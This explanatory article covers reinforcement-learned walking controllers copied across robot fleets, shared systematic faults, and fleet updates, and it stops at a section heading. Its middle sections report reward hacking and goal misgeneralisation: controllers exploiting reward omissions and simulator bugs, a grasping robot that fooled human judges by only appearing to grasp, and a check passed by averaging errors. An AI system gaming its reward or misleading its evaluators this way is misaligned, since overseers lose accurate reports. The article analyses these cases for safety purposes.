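# Learned robot controllers that repeat the same unintended behaviour across many robots

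## How a learned robot controller is made and copied

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. For decades engineers wrote the controllers of walking robots by hand. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting controller a policy. The manufacturer copies the finished network into its robots, and the robots that run the same version make up a fleet.

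Copying makes this kind of software cheap, but it also puts any unwanted response picked up in training into every unit. If a network learns in training to lurch backwards when one foot slides on a metal grating, every robot in the fleet has that habit until someone changes the network. The trigger is the slide and the grating as they appear in the sensor readings, and the lurch is a shared fault. People disagree about how worrying this is. Some regard it as a new hazard, while others expect large fleets to make the robots safer, because a fault found once can be corrected everywhere. A third group would contain the controller with an independent safety system, and a fourth hopes to certify the controller itself.

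### One control cycle

*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-legged robot with twelve motorised joints that walks, runs, climbs stairs and jumps under learned control. Fifty times a second, the robot's onboard computer assembles a list of fifty numbers, including the body's rate of turn, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, the speed the operator has asked for and the control network's previous output. The computer combines the latest 21 lists and feeds all 1,050 numbers to the network. The network outputs twelve numbers, which set a target position for each joint.

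A simpler and faster loop sits between these targets and the motors. On the physical robot it runs 500 times a second and computes a torque, or twisting force, for each joint:

$$\tau = K_P\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_D\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q$ is the joint's actual position and $\dot{q}$ its speed. The constants $K_P$ and $K_D$ set stiffness and damping, so the joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it to the target while a damper resisted fast movement. Engineers choose both constants. The learned part of the system outputs the target positions, and a standard control method moves the joints to them.

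Such networks are small. The one Wu and colleagues describe has about 700,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, as calculated from its layer sizes. The network that controls Digit, a commercial humanoid, has fewer than a million, according to Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a larger network, with 10 million weights, that runs at 1,000 cycles a second and, by the company's count, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. The weights determine how the robot behaves. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that simply swapping one set of weights for another made the same controller behave vastly differently.

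### What training maximises

Training searches for the weights that score best on a single quantity. *One Policy to Run Them All*, a paper on legged robots of many shapes, uses the standard form, which for one task is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the controller that has those weights.
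- $\tau$ is here a trajectory (not a torque): one run of the robot, from its start to a fall or a time limit.
- $t$ counts the control cycles of the run, up to the last one, $T$.
- $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at cycle $t$, and $a_t$ is the action, in this case the joint targets.
- $r$ is the reward function, the formula that scores each moment of behaviour.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
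- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the runs that the controller might produce.

The discount factor biases the controller somewhat towards near-term rewards. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.99, so at fifty cycles a second, a reward one second ahead keeps about 60% of its value and one five seconds ahead keeps about 8%.

The averaging matters more for safety. A bad outcome that occurs in one simulated run in a million lowers $J$ by only a millionth of its penalty, so training does little to prevent it unless an engineer makes the penalty enormous or the situation common. Boston Dynamics, in an account of its four-legged robot Spot, says that training yields a policy that "works better on average" across the simulated environments. Such a policy can still respond very badly in rare situations.

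The controller also receives only partial information about the state. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) formally distinguishes the true state $s_t$, which the simulator holds, from the observation $o_t$, the partial sensor measurements that the controller receives. A dry floor and an icy one can give a robot without cameras the same readings until a foot slips, so its controller has no basis for treating them differently before then.

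Engineers have to express everything they want from the robot in the reward, $r$. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with fewer than ten terms, where earlier designs often had more than twenty. The robot earns reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet properly and staying up. It loses reward for leaning, extreme joint positions, crossing its feet and jerky commands, but no term concerns a person standing next to it. The run ends if any part of the body other than a foot touches the ground.

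Developers also patch reward functions to discourage unwanted behaviour. Wu and colleagues reward a jumping robot for reaching a set height and include a penalty "to prevent spurious small hops", presumably because the robot had earned reward by making small hops.

### From the simulator to the robot

A robot that learns by trial and error falls often at first. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a small legged robot directly on the hardware but warned that extensive trial and error can damage such machines. Falls don't damage simulated robots, and one computer can run thousands of them.

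The method common today follows *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), which simulated thousands of copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor. All the copies run the current network for a moment, the algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that earned more reward than expected, and the cycle repeats. Robots that fall start over, and those that cross their patch of ground move on to one with taller steps or steeper slopes. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for uneven ground, where comparable projects had needed between 12 and 120 hours. Seo and colleagues have since trained a full humanoid to walk in 15 minutes.

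Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a manufacturer following the same steps. The company simulated thousands of its Figure 02 humanoids in parallel, each with different physical parameters, and exposed them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. A single network learned to control them all, and a few hours of computing produced years of simulated walking. The reward function favoured imitating recorded human strides, with heel-strike, toe-off and swinging arms. It also included terms for commanded speed, power consumption and resistance to pushes. The company says that without the human reference, training might have settled on a strategy that did not look like human walking.

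A simulated robot only approximates a real one, and Figure AI acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". To transfer the policy to real robots, the company uses domain randomisation and a torque loop that runs at around 1,000 cycles a second to correct errors in the model of the motors.

Domain randomisation means varying friction, mass, noise and pushes in simulation so that the controller also works on real robots. Wu and colleagues vary floor friction from 0.2 to 1.5, body mass from 2 kg below nominal to 5 kg above, and motor strength, for walking, from 70% to 100%. Every ten seconds, a shove changes the body's speed by up to 2 metres per second. A controller that works across all these ranges should also work on the real robot, provided that the robot and its floor fall within them. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning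 for Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that the technique makes the controller more robust but also more conservative. People choose the ranges, so the controller first meets any conditions they didn't think to include when it is already in use, for example in a warehouse.

A learned controller may still cope with conditions outside its training range. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, unveiled as a product in January 2026, has since learned to pick up a small refrigerator and carry it across a room. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, explains that the team started from an animation of the move and rewarded the robot for staying close to it and for keeping the load steady in its grippers. The simulator pushed and pulled on both the robot and the refrigerator during millions of hours of practice. The team then tested on hardware and used the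 results to adjust the training. They had trained for loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), and the real robot moved more than 100 pounds (45 kg). That is impressive, but one successful demonstration is little evidence of how often such lifts fail. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* made a similar complaint about Helix 02, for which Figure did not give error rates or the number of attempts.

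### Frozen weights, many copies

When training ends, the weights normally stop changing. Wu and colleagues export the network as a file and load it onto the robot's computer. In *ForPC* (2026), a humanoid pushes a cart using networks taken straight from simulation, and the researchers did not adjust any parameters even when the cart's load changed.

Such a file is very easy to copy. Figure AI filmed ten robots walking on the same network "with no tweaks or changes" and hopes to extend this to thousands. Boston Dynamics told Robotics 24/7 (*CES 2026*) that once one Atlas has learned a task, the whole fleet can have it immediately. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a single network that controls humanoids from several manufacturers, with an identical copy on each robot's own computer. A fault in such a network would affect robots from more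 than one company.

The copies give identical outputs for identical inputs, with two qualifications. Some networks, including Digit's, carry an internal memory from one cycle to the next, so the recent history of inputs must also be identical. Others compute a probability distribution and draw each action from it at random, so two robots with identical inputs compute the same distribution but can move differently.

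In practice, the inputs are never quite identical. One robot has a worn knee, another has a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope, and a third works on a wet floor. A controller with frozen weights can also still adapt its movements, as Atlas does when it adjusts its grip while the refrigerator settles against its body. So ten robots with the same fault will fail together only to the extent that their circumstances are correlated.

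Hand-written controllers are copied across robots too. The main alternative to learning for legged robots is model predictive control, a hand-engineered method that repeatedly predicts the robot's motion from a physical model and picks the best next action. Spot's older controller compared dozens of such predictions in under a millisecond and used the best-scoring one. A mistake in that code would also have been present in every Spot. Learned and hand-written controllers differ in what an engineer can inspect. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) lists interpretability and explicit constraints among the attractions of model predictive control. For example, a limit on how far the body may lean can be a line in the program. A learned controller gets its limits from the reward function, and they are spread over hundreds of thousands of weights.

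The older method has weaknesses too. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that it usually relies on simplified physics, which limits its accuracy when feet and ground interact in complicated ways. Boston Dynamics found that changing Spot's selection rule to fix one kind of failure risked making the robot perform worse in other situations. Spot now combines a learned policy with a model-based controller, and the company tests each new version in simulation and on its own robots before releasing it to customers.

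A robot could also keep learning after it is sold. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion* describes a research controller that learns a model of the disturbances acting on the robot as it walks, and uses that model to plan. Robots that learned separately would come to behave differently, which should make identical failures rarer. But each robot would then no longer be running the software that the manufacturer tested.

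### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers had terms for shared faults long before robots were trained to walk. Many of these terms come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems.

A hazard is "a potential source of harm". A pan of hot oil on a stove is one, whether or not anybody gets burned. (A chapter from RVS, a German group that works on system safety, objects that neither "potential" nor "source" is a clear notion, but the definition has stuck.)

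Random hardware failures come from physical wear. Nobody can predict when a particular light bulb will burn out, but the manufacturer knows fairly well how many in a thousand will fail each year.

IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's definitions, describes a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or a similar factor can eliminate it. For example, if the programmer of a digital clock forgot leap years, every clock of that model shows 1 March on 29 February, and replacing one with another of the same model does not help. A later technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, says that such failures occur with a probability of 1 when their conditions are met.

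In a common-cause failure, one event disables several things at once, as when a blown fuse silences two smoke alarms on the same circuit. The IEC definition covers separate channels within one system, such as duplicate sensors. Applying the term to a fleet goes beyond that definition, since robots in ten different warehouses are not backups for one another. The broader use is still helpful because every robot in the fleet has the same cause of failure.

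A flaw in a learned controller is the same kind of fault as the clock's. Recreating the sensor readings brings the response back, or at least makes it as probable as before, and replacing the motors does not remove it. Somebody can open the clock's calendar code and find the missing rule, whereas the controller's response came out of an optimisation for which engineers wrote a reward function, a simulator and a set of ranges. Its trigger is some region in a space of 1,050 numbers that no requirement, comment or line of code describes. The standard's examples of causes are human errors in specification, design and implementation, which fit this case only loosely. A draft third edition, IEC (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software.

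The distinction matters when estimating risk. A manufacturer can estimate how many knee motors will fail next year from how many failed last year. Systematic failures can't be estimated this way, according to the 1997 draft, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. With a learned controller, prediction is even harder because the engineers do not yet know which events to look for.

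## The view that learned controllers are a new kind of hazard

People who regard learned controllers as a new kind of hazard worry that a robot in perfect working order will kick, lunge or grip with good timing and full strength, whereas a robot with a worn-out knee motor limps or collapses. The working robot makes this movement because it earned more reward in training than the alternatives. It will repeat the movement whenever the conditions that triggered it return, and so will every other robot in the fleet.

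Few people would dispute that the behaviour repeats across robots, because they all run the same frozen weights. It is harder to prove that the robots perform it competently. Competence matters because a well-executed kick hits harder than a stumble, and because the robot stays upright and its training statistics look healthy, so the usual signs of trouble are missing.

### A kick that pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a reward function takes off 10 points for a fall and 0.2 points for a wide recovery kick, in which the robot throws a leg out sideways to catch its balance. After a shove, the robot falls 15% of the time if it takes small steps and 1% of the time if it kicks. The expected costs are:

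$$\text{small steps: } 0.15 \times 10 = 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{kick: } 0.2 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.3$$

The penalty for the kick is a fifth as large, at 0.2 points. Training would favour the kick even if it cut the risk of a fall by only three percentage points, because that would save 0.3 points on average. So the controller kicks whenever something pushes it.

The simulator contains no people, so the kick never hits anyone and its total penalty is 0.2. Nobody does the shoving either. In the training that Wu and colleagues describe, the program simulates a shove by changing the speed of the robot's body. In a warehouse, a shove often comes from a person standing within reach of the leg, so the kick tends to be triggered when there is someone for it to hit, which never happened in training.

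Adding people to the simulator helps only if the engineers choose the right values for how often people are nearby and how heavily to penalise hitting them. Suppose a kick that hits someone loses $H$ points, and a person stands within reach in a fraction $q$ of the simulated shoves. A controller without cameras can't detect people, so it has to respond to every shove in the same way. The kick then loses $0.3 + qH$ points on average, while small steps still lose 1.5, if we ignore the chance that a falling robot lands on somebody. Training therefore produces small steps instead of the kick once $qH$ exceeds 1.2. If people are near in half of the shoves, a penalty of 2.5 is enough. If they are near in one shove in a hundred, the penalty has to be above 120, or twelve times the penalty for a fall, and the resulting robot falls fifteen times as often as the one that kicks. A robot that could see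 people might learn to kick when nobody is within reach and take small steps when somebody is.

### Rewards that leave something out

The kick is harmful because the reward function omits people. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) measured the effect of a less dangerous omission in a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall. Bora had removed the penalty on twisting the waist because it came from a configuration for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on 100% of steps. This version logged a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8% against 5.3%), so an engineer who compared only those figures would have chosen it.

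If no term in the reward applies to a joint, small side effects determine where it goes. If twisting a little further always raises the reward slightly, the joint keeps going until it hits the mechanical stop.

A term can also be present and too weak. Designers commonly reward a robot for matching its commanded speed with a bell-shaped formula:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v_{\text{command}} - v)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

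Here $v$ is the actual speed and $\sigma$ sets how gradually the reward falls as the speed error grows. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a robot that is commanded to stand still but drifts at 0.2 metres per second receives 85% of the full reward. The curve is flat at the top, so a very slow drift reduces the reward very little, and any slight advantage from stepping forward outweighs that loss. Bora's robot crept forward every time the commanded speed was zero. Adding a penalty proportional to the drift reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

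The speed-reward formula is in ordinary use. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) lists a speed term of the same form and width among the rewards for controllers that ran on a physical Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The G1 doesn't necessarily creep, since other reward terms may prevent it.

Leaving terms out of the reward can also make a gait more violent. In *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), a humanoid trained with the full reward took about 12 control cycles, or roughly a quarter of a second, per step and put its foot down gently. When trained without the foot-height term or without the stumbling penalty, it stepped faster and its feet hit the ground with dangerous spikes of force. The comparison presumably took place in simulation, because the paper treats hardware damage as a risk for later deployment.

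Fall penalties also have side effects. Bora tried to teach the humanoid to lift one leg by rewarding it for following a hand-written movement. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass lay 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so no controller could have followed the movement without falling. The controller learned to keep both feet on the floor, which never causes a fall. An automatic check passed this behaviour at every stage because it averaged the error over all the tracked joints and the whole movement. The average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, below the limit of 0.25, but the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by about one radian (59 degrees).

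An obvious remedy is to let people judge the behaviour directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network learns to give every moment of behaviour a score, such that the scores account for the choices:

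$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores of the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The controller then trains to maximise the learned score, while the person keeps judging clips of its latest behaviour. After 700 comparisons, the controllers did nearly as well on the simulated robot tasks as those trained on the true reward.

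The weakness is that people can reward only what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot meant to grasp objects. The judges watched from a single viewpoint, and the robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. Clips in which the gripper covered the object won comparisons, so training produced more of them, which requires no intention to deceive. The researchers drew thick white lines into the scene to help the judges estimate depth, which solved this particular problem.

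The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques. Christiano and colleagues report in the appendix that they removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. Torque is one of the things that matter most for a robot that works beside people.

### Errors in the simulator

Sometimes the reward is correct but the simulated world is inaccurate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve controllers and designs by copying and mutating the ones that score best. This method differs from reinforcement learning, but both keep whatever raises the score.

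In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the number for the force grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as no stress. In another case, researchers evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that a creature's underside could sink into the floor before the simulator detected it. The physics engine then pushed the creature back out, which sent it gliding along.

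This happens in reinforcement learning too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 cases, retells the story of simulated agents that played hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

In another case from the collection, a simulated humanoid's runs normally ended when its torso dropped too low. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed that rule and searched for varied ways of moving forward. The robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the floor. Seo and colleagues trained their humanoid under a similar rule, and a single rule like this may be all that prevents a whole family of strange gaits.

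These collections show that such exploits happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and were looking for surprising ones. There is also good reason to think that the most extreme exploits pose little danger on real robots, because they stop working there. A controller that depends on free energy from a simulated floor will fail on its first hardware trial, because a real floor doesn't supply any.

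Milder exploits survive the move to hardware. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a controller can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting the motors. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function and choose the randomisation ranges for a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, then tested the controllers on a real five-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second. They asked GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward function, such as terms for smooth and stable movement. They also tested an initial controller under many simulated conditions to find which ranges it could cope with, and gave GPT-4 those limits.

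| Reward function written by | Randomisation ranges | Average speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Chosen by people | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, without safety instructions | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Chosen by GPT-4 within tested limits | 1.66 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Chosen by GPT-4 without limits | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Chosen by GPT-4 within untested default limits | 0.08 |

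In each of the last two rows, 15 of the 16 controllers moved in a "jerky and dangerous" way, and many immediately tripped the protection that cuts power to the motors. All of these controllers had trained on the reward function with the safety terms. The randomisation ranges caused the dangerous gaits, so these rows are not evidence that a missing reward term made the real robot dangerous. The second row doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because that controller also trained without any randomisation.

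Ma and colleagues also tried setting the ranges to the full width of the tested limits. The robot ran at 1.43 metres per second, but sensors on its hips recorded excessive torque. The researchers attribute this to the width of the ranges, especially the one for friction. Presumably a controller that must handle surfaces from ice to rubber pushes harder than an ordinary floor requires. This is closer to the worry about competent harm than the jerky gaits are, because a robot that runs well but pushes too hard could easily go on sale, whereas one that shakes until its power cuts out fails within seconds in front of its engineers.

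### Situations missing from training

Bora's humanoid trained with its arms fixed at its sides. When Bora later held one of its arms out sideways, the robot's tilt quadrupled in two seconds and it fell. The outstretched arm put a steady sideways load on a hip joint that already carried the heaviest load in the body, and the controller had never been trained with that sideways load.

Stronger shoves had a more gradual effect. Training had included shoves that changed the body's speed by up to 0.5 metres per second, and at that strength 3% of the walking robots fell. The share rose to 27% at 1 metre per second and 47% at 2 metres per second. As one would expect, the robot performs worse as conditions move away from those it trained in.

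This view predicts harm from a controller that is performing competently, so a fall doesn't fit, though it can hurt a bystander. To cause competent harm, whatever was missing from training must leave the controller's skill intact, as a nearby person does. If the robot has no cameras, its readings after a shove are the same whether it stands alone or next to a child, so it carries out the kick as well as it did in training. A monitor that looked for unusual sensor readings would find none, because the readings are well within the training range. The consequence of the kick differs, but the sensors don't measure it.

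Laboratories often hang a legged robot from a strap or a small crane so that it can't fall on anyone. Suppose the robot hangs at a slight angle with its feet off the floor, a situation that never arose in simulation. The controller detects the tilt and moves the legs to correct it, but the feet meet no ground, so the tilt remains and the controller moves the legs again. The swinging legs make the body swing too, and the network soon receives a history of readings unlike anything in its training. Violent thrashing is a plausible result, though it isn't guaranteed.

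Engineers can add tethers and bystanders to the simulator once they think of them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in an essay announcing a research organisation for robot safety, doubt that engineers will ever finish doing this. They give the example of a robot in a kitchen with a child, where they expect any specification of safe behaviour to have gaps that nobody can list beforehand. They have an organisation to promote, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove such a list complete. Still, a manufacturer might not need a complete list. Penalising all fast leg movement would discourage the kick whether or not anybody had thought of the child, but the robot would fall more often.

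### A goal that matched only in training

Suppose engineers train a robot to carry boxes to a marked pallet, and in every simulated room the pallet is in the brightest corner. Carrying boxes to the brightest spot earns the same reward as carrying them to the pallet, so training does not distinguish between the two behaviours. In a real warehouse, the brightest spot may be a doorway. A robot that had learned to head for the light would still carry boxes skilfully, but it would leave them in the doorway and block the exit.

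Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defined it and distinguished it from ordinary loss of skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) made the same distinction between a controller that acts incompetently in new conditions and one that competently pursues something its designers did not intend. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the problem occurs only when training was not diverse enough, or when a stand-in goal matched the real one in training but diverges from it in use.

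The distinction affects how a controller can be repaired. More training usually makes a clumsy controller less clumsy. But if the controller's goal is wrong, measures that normally help it handle new conditions may do nothing or make things worse, according to the 2022 paper. In the invented example of the kick, training on harder shoves would make the kick faster and better timed.

The 2021 paper found that more varied training reduced the problem. Its agents trained on computer games that generate new levels at random, a method meant to produce skills that carry over, but they still went wrong in slightly modified versions. For robots, the usual source of variety is domain randomisation, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that this still produced goal misgeneralisation in simple grid worlds.

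The paper traces this to what training maximises. Ordinary training looks for the controller $\pi$ with the best average result over the simulated worlds $e$. The alternative looks for the controller whose worst shortfall is smallest:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[V(\pi, e)\right] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_\pi \; \max_e \left[V^*(e) - V(\pi, e)\right]$$

$V(\pi, e)$ is the score controller $\pi$ gets in world $e$, and $V^*(e)$ is the best score any controller could get there. The shortfall in square brackets is called regret.

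The invented kick shows how ordinary training differs from minimising the worst regret. Suppose hitting a person loses 100 points, and a person is within reach in one simulated shove in a thousand. The kick then loses 0.4 points on average and small steps lose 1.5, so ordinary training keeps the kick. With a person in reach, the kick loses 100.3 points and small steps lose 1.5, so the kick has a regret of 98.8. With nobody in reach, the kick loses 0.3 points and small steps lose 1.5, so small steps have a regret of only 1.2. Minimising the worst regret therefore picks small steps, however rarely a person is within reach.

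The 2025 paper proves that the form of goal misgeneralisation it describes can't occur under this second objective. It also finds that existing regret-based training methods are less prone to the problem, though they don't always reach the optimum. Somebody still has to put a person in at least one simulated world for the method to work.

For robots that only walk, this is the least well supported part of the case. The experiments use games and grids, and a walking controller has little room for a goal of its own because an operator or another program chooses where it goes. The idea better fits controllers that decide which object to pick up or where to put it, but it can also apply to balance. Keeping the measured tilt at zero amounts to standing safely when the robot is on a floor, but not when it is hanging from a crane hook.

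### Incidents on real robots

The best-known incidents involve the H1, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Much of the available information about them is second-hand. *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, a machine-written entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a test in China in May 2025. The robot moved erratically, endangered an engineer and knocked over the computer controlling it, and people stopped it by cutting all power. The entry calls this an attack, but it attributes the movements to badly tuned algorithms for rebalancing the robot, which implies that the robot was not targeting anyone.

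The OECD's summary *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing*, also machine-written, describes an H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in July 2025. The crane collapsed, and nearby technicians narrowly escaped injury. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes what seems to be the same event to "a malfunction during operation". Neither source explains why the robot malfunctioned.

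According to the entry for the May incident, software that was trying to rebalance the robot made it move dangerously, as happened with the tethered robot above. The July robot hung from a crane, so a similar loop may have made it thrash, but that is a guess. The two incidents would support the new-hazard view if learned controllers had caused them, but neither entry establishes that. "Badly tuned" could equally describe a network with a poor reward function or the hand-set constants of a conventional balance controller. The new-hazard view also depends on repetition, and there is no evidence in the entries of whether a second H1 would have done the same in the same position.

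In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a child. Reports described the robot as remotely operated, so a person may well have commanded the kick, or at least steered the robot to where the child was standing. A learned controller could still have turned the command into leg movements without accounting for anyone in the way. But based on what is known, the case is better evidence about the risks of operating robots near children than about what training produces.

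The harm a bad movement does depends on the machine's strength. Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit against the company that its humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Yang and colleagues repeat the allegation without reporting any ruling on it, so it is best read as one side's claim in a dispute. Even if accurate, it describes what the robots are physically capable of and doesn't show that a learned controller ever produced such a blow unprompted. That much force would, however, make the consequences much worse if one did.

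The evidence is stronger in simulation than on physical robots. In simulation, training has repeatedly produced movements that score well but that nobody wanted. The clearest published experiment on physical robots is still the one by Ma and colleagues from 2024, and most of its dangerous controllers were too clumsy to get past a first trial. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 were dangerous, but their causes are uncertain. Logs from several robots showing the same well-executed, harmful response to the same trigger would make a convincing case. Driverless-car recalls come closer to this, but a recall report does not necessarily trace the fault to a component trained by reinforcement learning.

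### Hand-written controllers fail systematically too

The main objection is that this hazard is not new, because robots running the same hand-written controller also share its faults. The H1 that endangered the engineer would be an example if it ran a conventional balance controller with bad settings.

The usual reply is that engineers can read hand-written code. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier generation of robots that reacted to their sensors through fixed if-then rules. When such a robot kicks, an engineer can find the rule responsible, work out what else would trigger it, and change it. A learned controller has no such rule. Engineers usually repair it by adjusting the reward or the simulator and training again, which may alter movements unrelated to the fault.

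This reply is right about repairs but too strong about prevention. The simulator bugs described above were all in hand-written code. Anyone on those projects could have read the line where the aircraft's braking force overflowed, but apparently nobody noticed the problem until an automatic search exploited it. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case in the Atari game Q\*bert, where a search program found a sequence of moves that kept adding points indefinitely. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of the bug, though people had played the game for decades. Repairs to hand-written controllers can also have side effects, as Boston Dynamics found when it adjusted the rule Spot used to choose its next movement.

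A better argument for calling the hazard new concerns where the faults come from. If a programmer mistypes a number, the fault is arbitrary, and most arbitrary faults make a robot worse at its job, so it stumbles or stops and somebody notices. Training tries an enormous number of variations and keeps the ones that raise the score. If the reward function does not account for something, such as a twisted waist, a hidden object or a person within reach of a leg, training tends to keep any movement that gains from the omission and refine it until it works very well.

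## The view that large fleets make learned controllers safer

Many developers see an advantage in running the same controller on many robots. When one robot slips on a wet ramp, its manufacturer can retrain the controller and send the new version to every unit. A person who slips learns to be careful there, but people at other sites learn nothing from it. On this view, an unwanted response is dangerous mainly until somebody discovers it, which happens sooner in a large fleet.

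### Finding rare faults sooner

Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger arises once in every 100,000 hours of operation. One robot working around the clock would take about eleven years to encounter it. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot* product page, customers have more than 1,500 of these robots. If each walked for four hours a day, together they would cover 6,000 hours a day and encounter the trigger after about 17 days.

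A large fleet also meets the trigger more often while engineers are working on the repair. If the first event alerts them, the expected number of events before the correction arrives is:

$$1 + N h \lambda D$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots, $h$ the hours each one works per day, $\lambda$ the rate of the trigger per hour and $D$ the number of days the repair takes. With a 30-day repair, the 1,500 robots would have 2.8 events in total. Without a repair, they would have about 22 every year. A fleet ten times as large would reveal the fault in under two days, but then have 18 further events during the 30-day repair. So a growing fleet needs faster repairs, or some way to stop the robots until the repair is done.

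The calculation also assumes that somebody reports the first event. If people report only one event in ten, an average of ten happen before the engineers hear of the fault. That number is the same for small and large fleets, although a large fleet reaches it sooner.

### How Boston Dynamics updates Spot

Boston Dynamics first gave customers a partly learned walking controller for Spot in release 4.0, according to its *Reinforcement Learning with Spot*. The company trained the controller in over a million simulations with randomly generated stairs, rough ground and floor friction. The reward function favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things.

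The engineers then tested the controller in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty. For example, they lowered the friction to find the slipperiest floor that the robot could cross reliably. They checked that the new controller did better than the existing one in specific scenarios and no worse in hundreds of others that the existing one already handled well.

Next, they installed it on an internal fleet that walks day and night, indoors and outdoors, over different stairs and floor materials and in simulated weather. Together, these robots run for more than 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to about twelve robots running nonstop. Engineers follow their performance on a dashboard and review the logs. If they can reproduce a fall in a physics simulator, they add it to the training or evaluation scenarios. Customers get the update after it has run for thousands of hours in simulation and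 on real robots.

Spot's previous controller already went hundreds of hours between falls on average. If the average was 500 hours, the internal fleet would give engineers about four falls a week to study. But it would encounter the hypothetical trigger, which occurs once per 100,000 hours, only about once a year. Customers' robots would encounter it every few weeks, so a fault that rare would probably reach customers before anyone found it.

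Boston Dynamics says that Spot is now "less likely to fall", even on very slippery surfaces, but does not say by how much. A later company retrospective credits reinforcement learning with "everyday reliability improvements", a claim that is just as hard to check. Fewer falls would still improve safety. The company's *Spot User Guide*, written for an earlier release, warns that falls can injure bystanders and tells people to stay at least two metres away.

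Most of this process would work equally well for a hand-written controller, and the company uses it for all software changes. The main difference with a learned controller is that engineers can let training find a better response to a fall. They still need to check hundreds of other scenarios, since retraining can have side effects too.

### Learning from 96 robots

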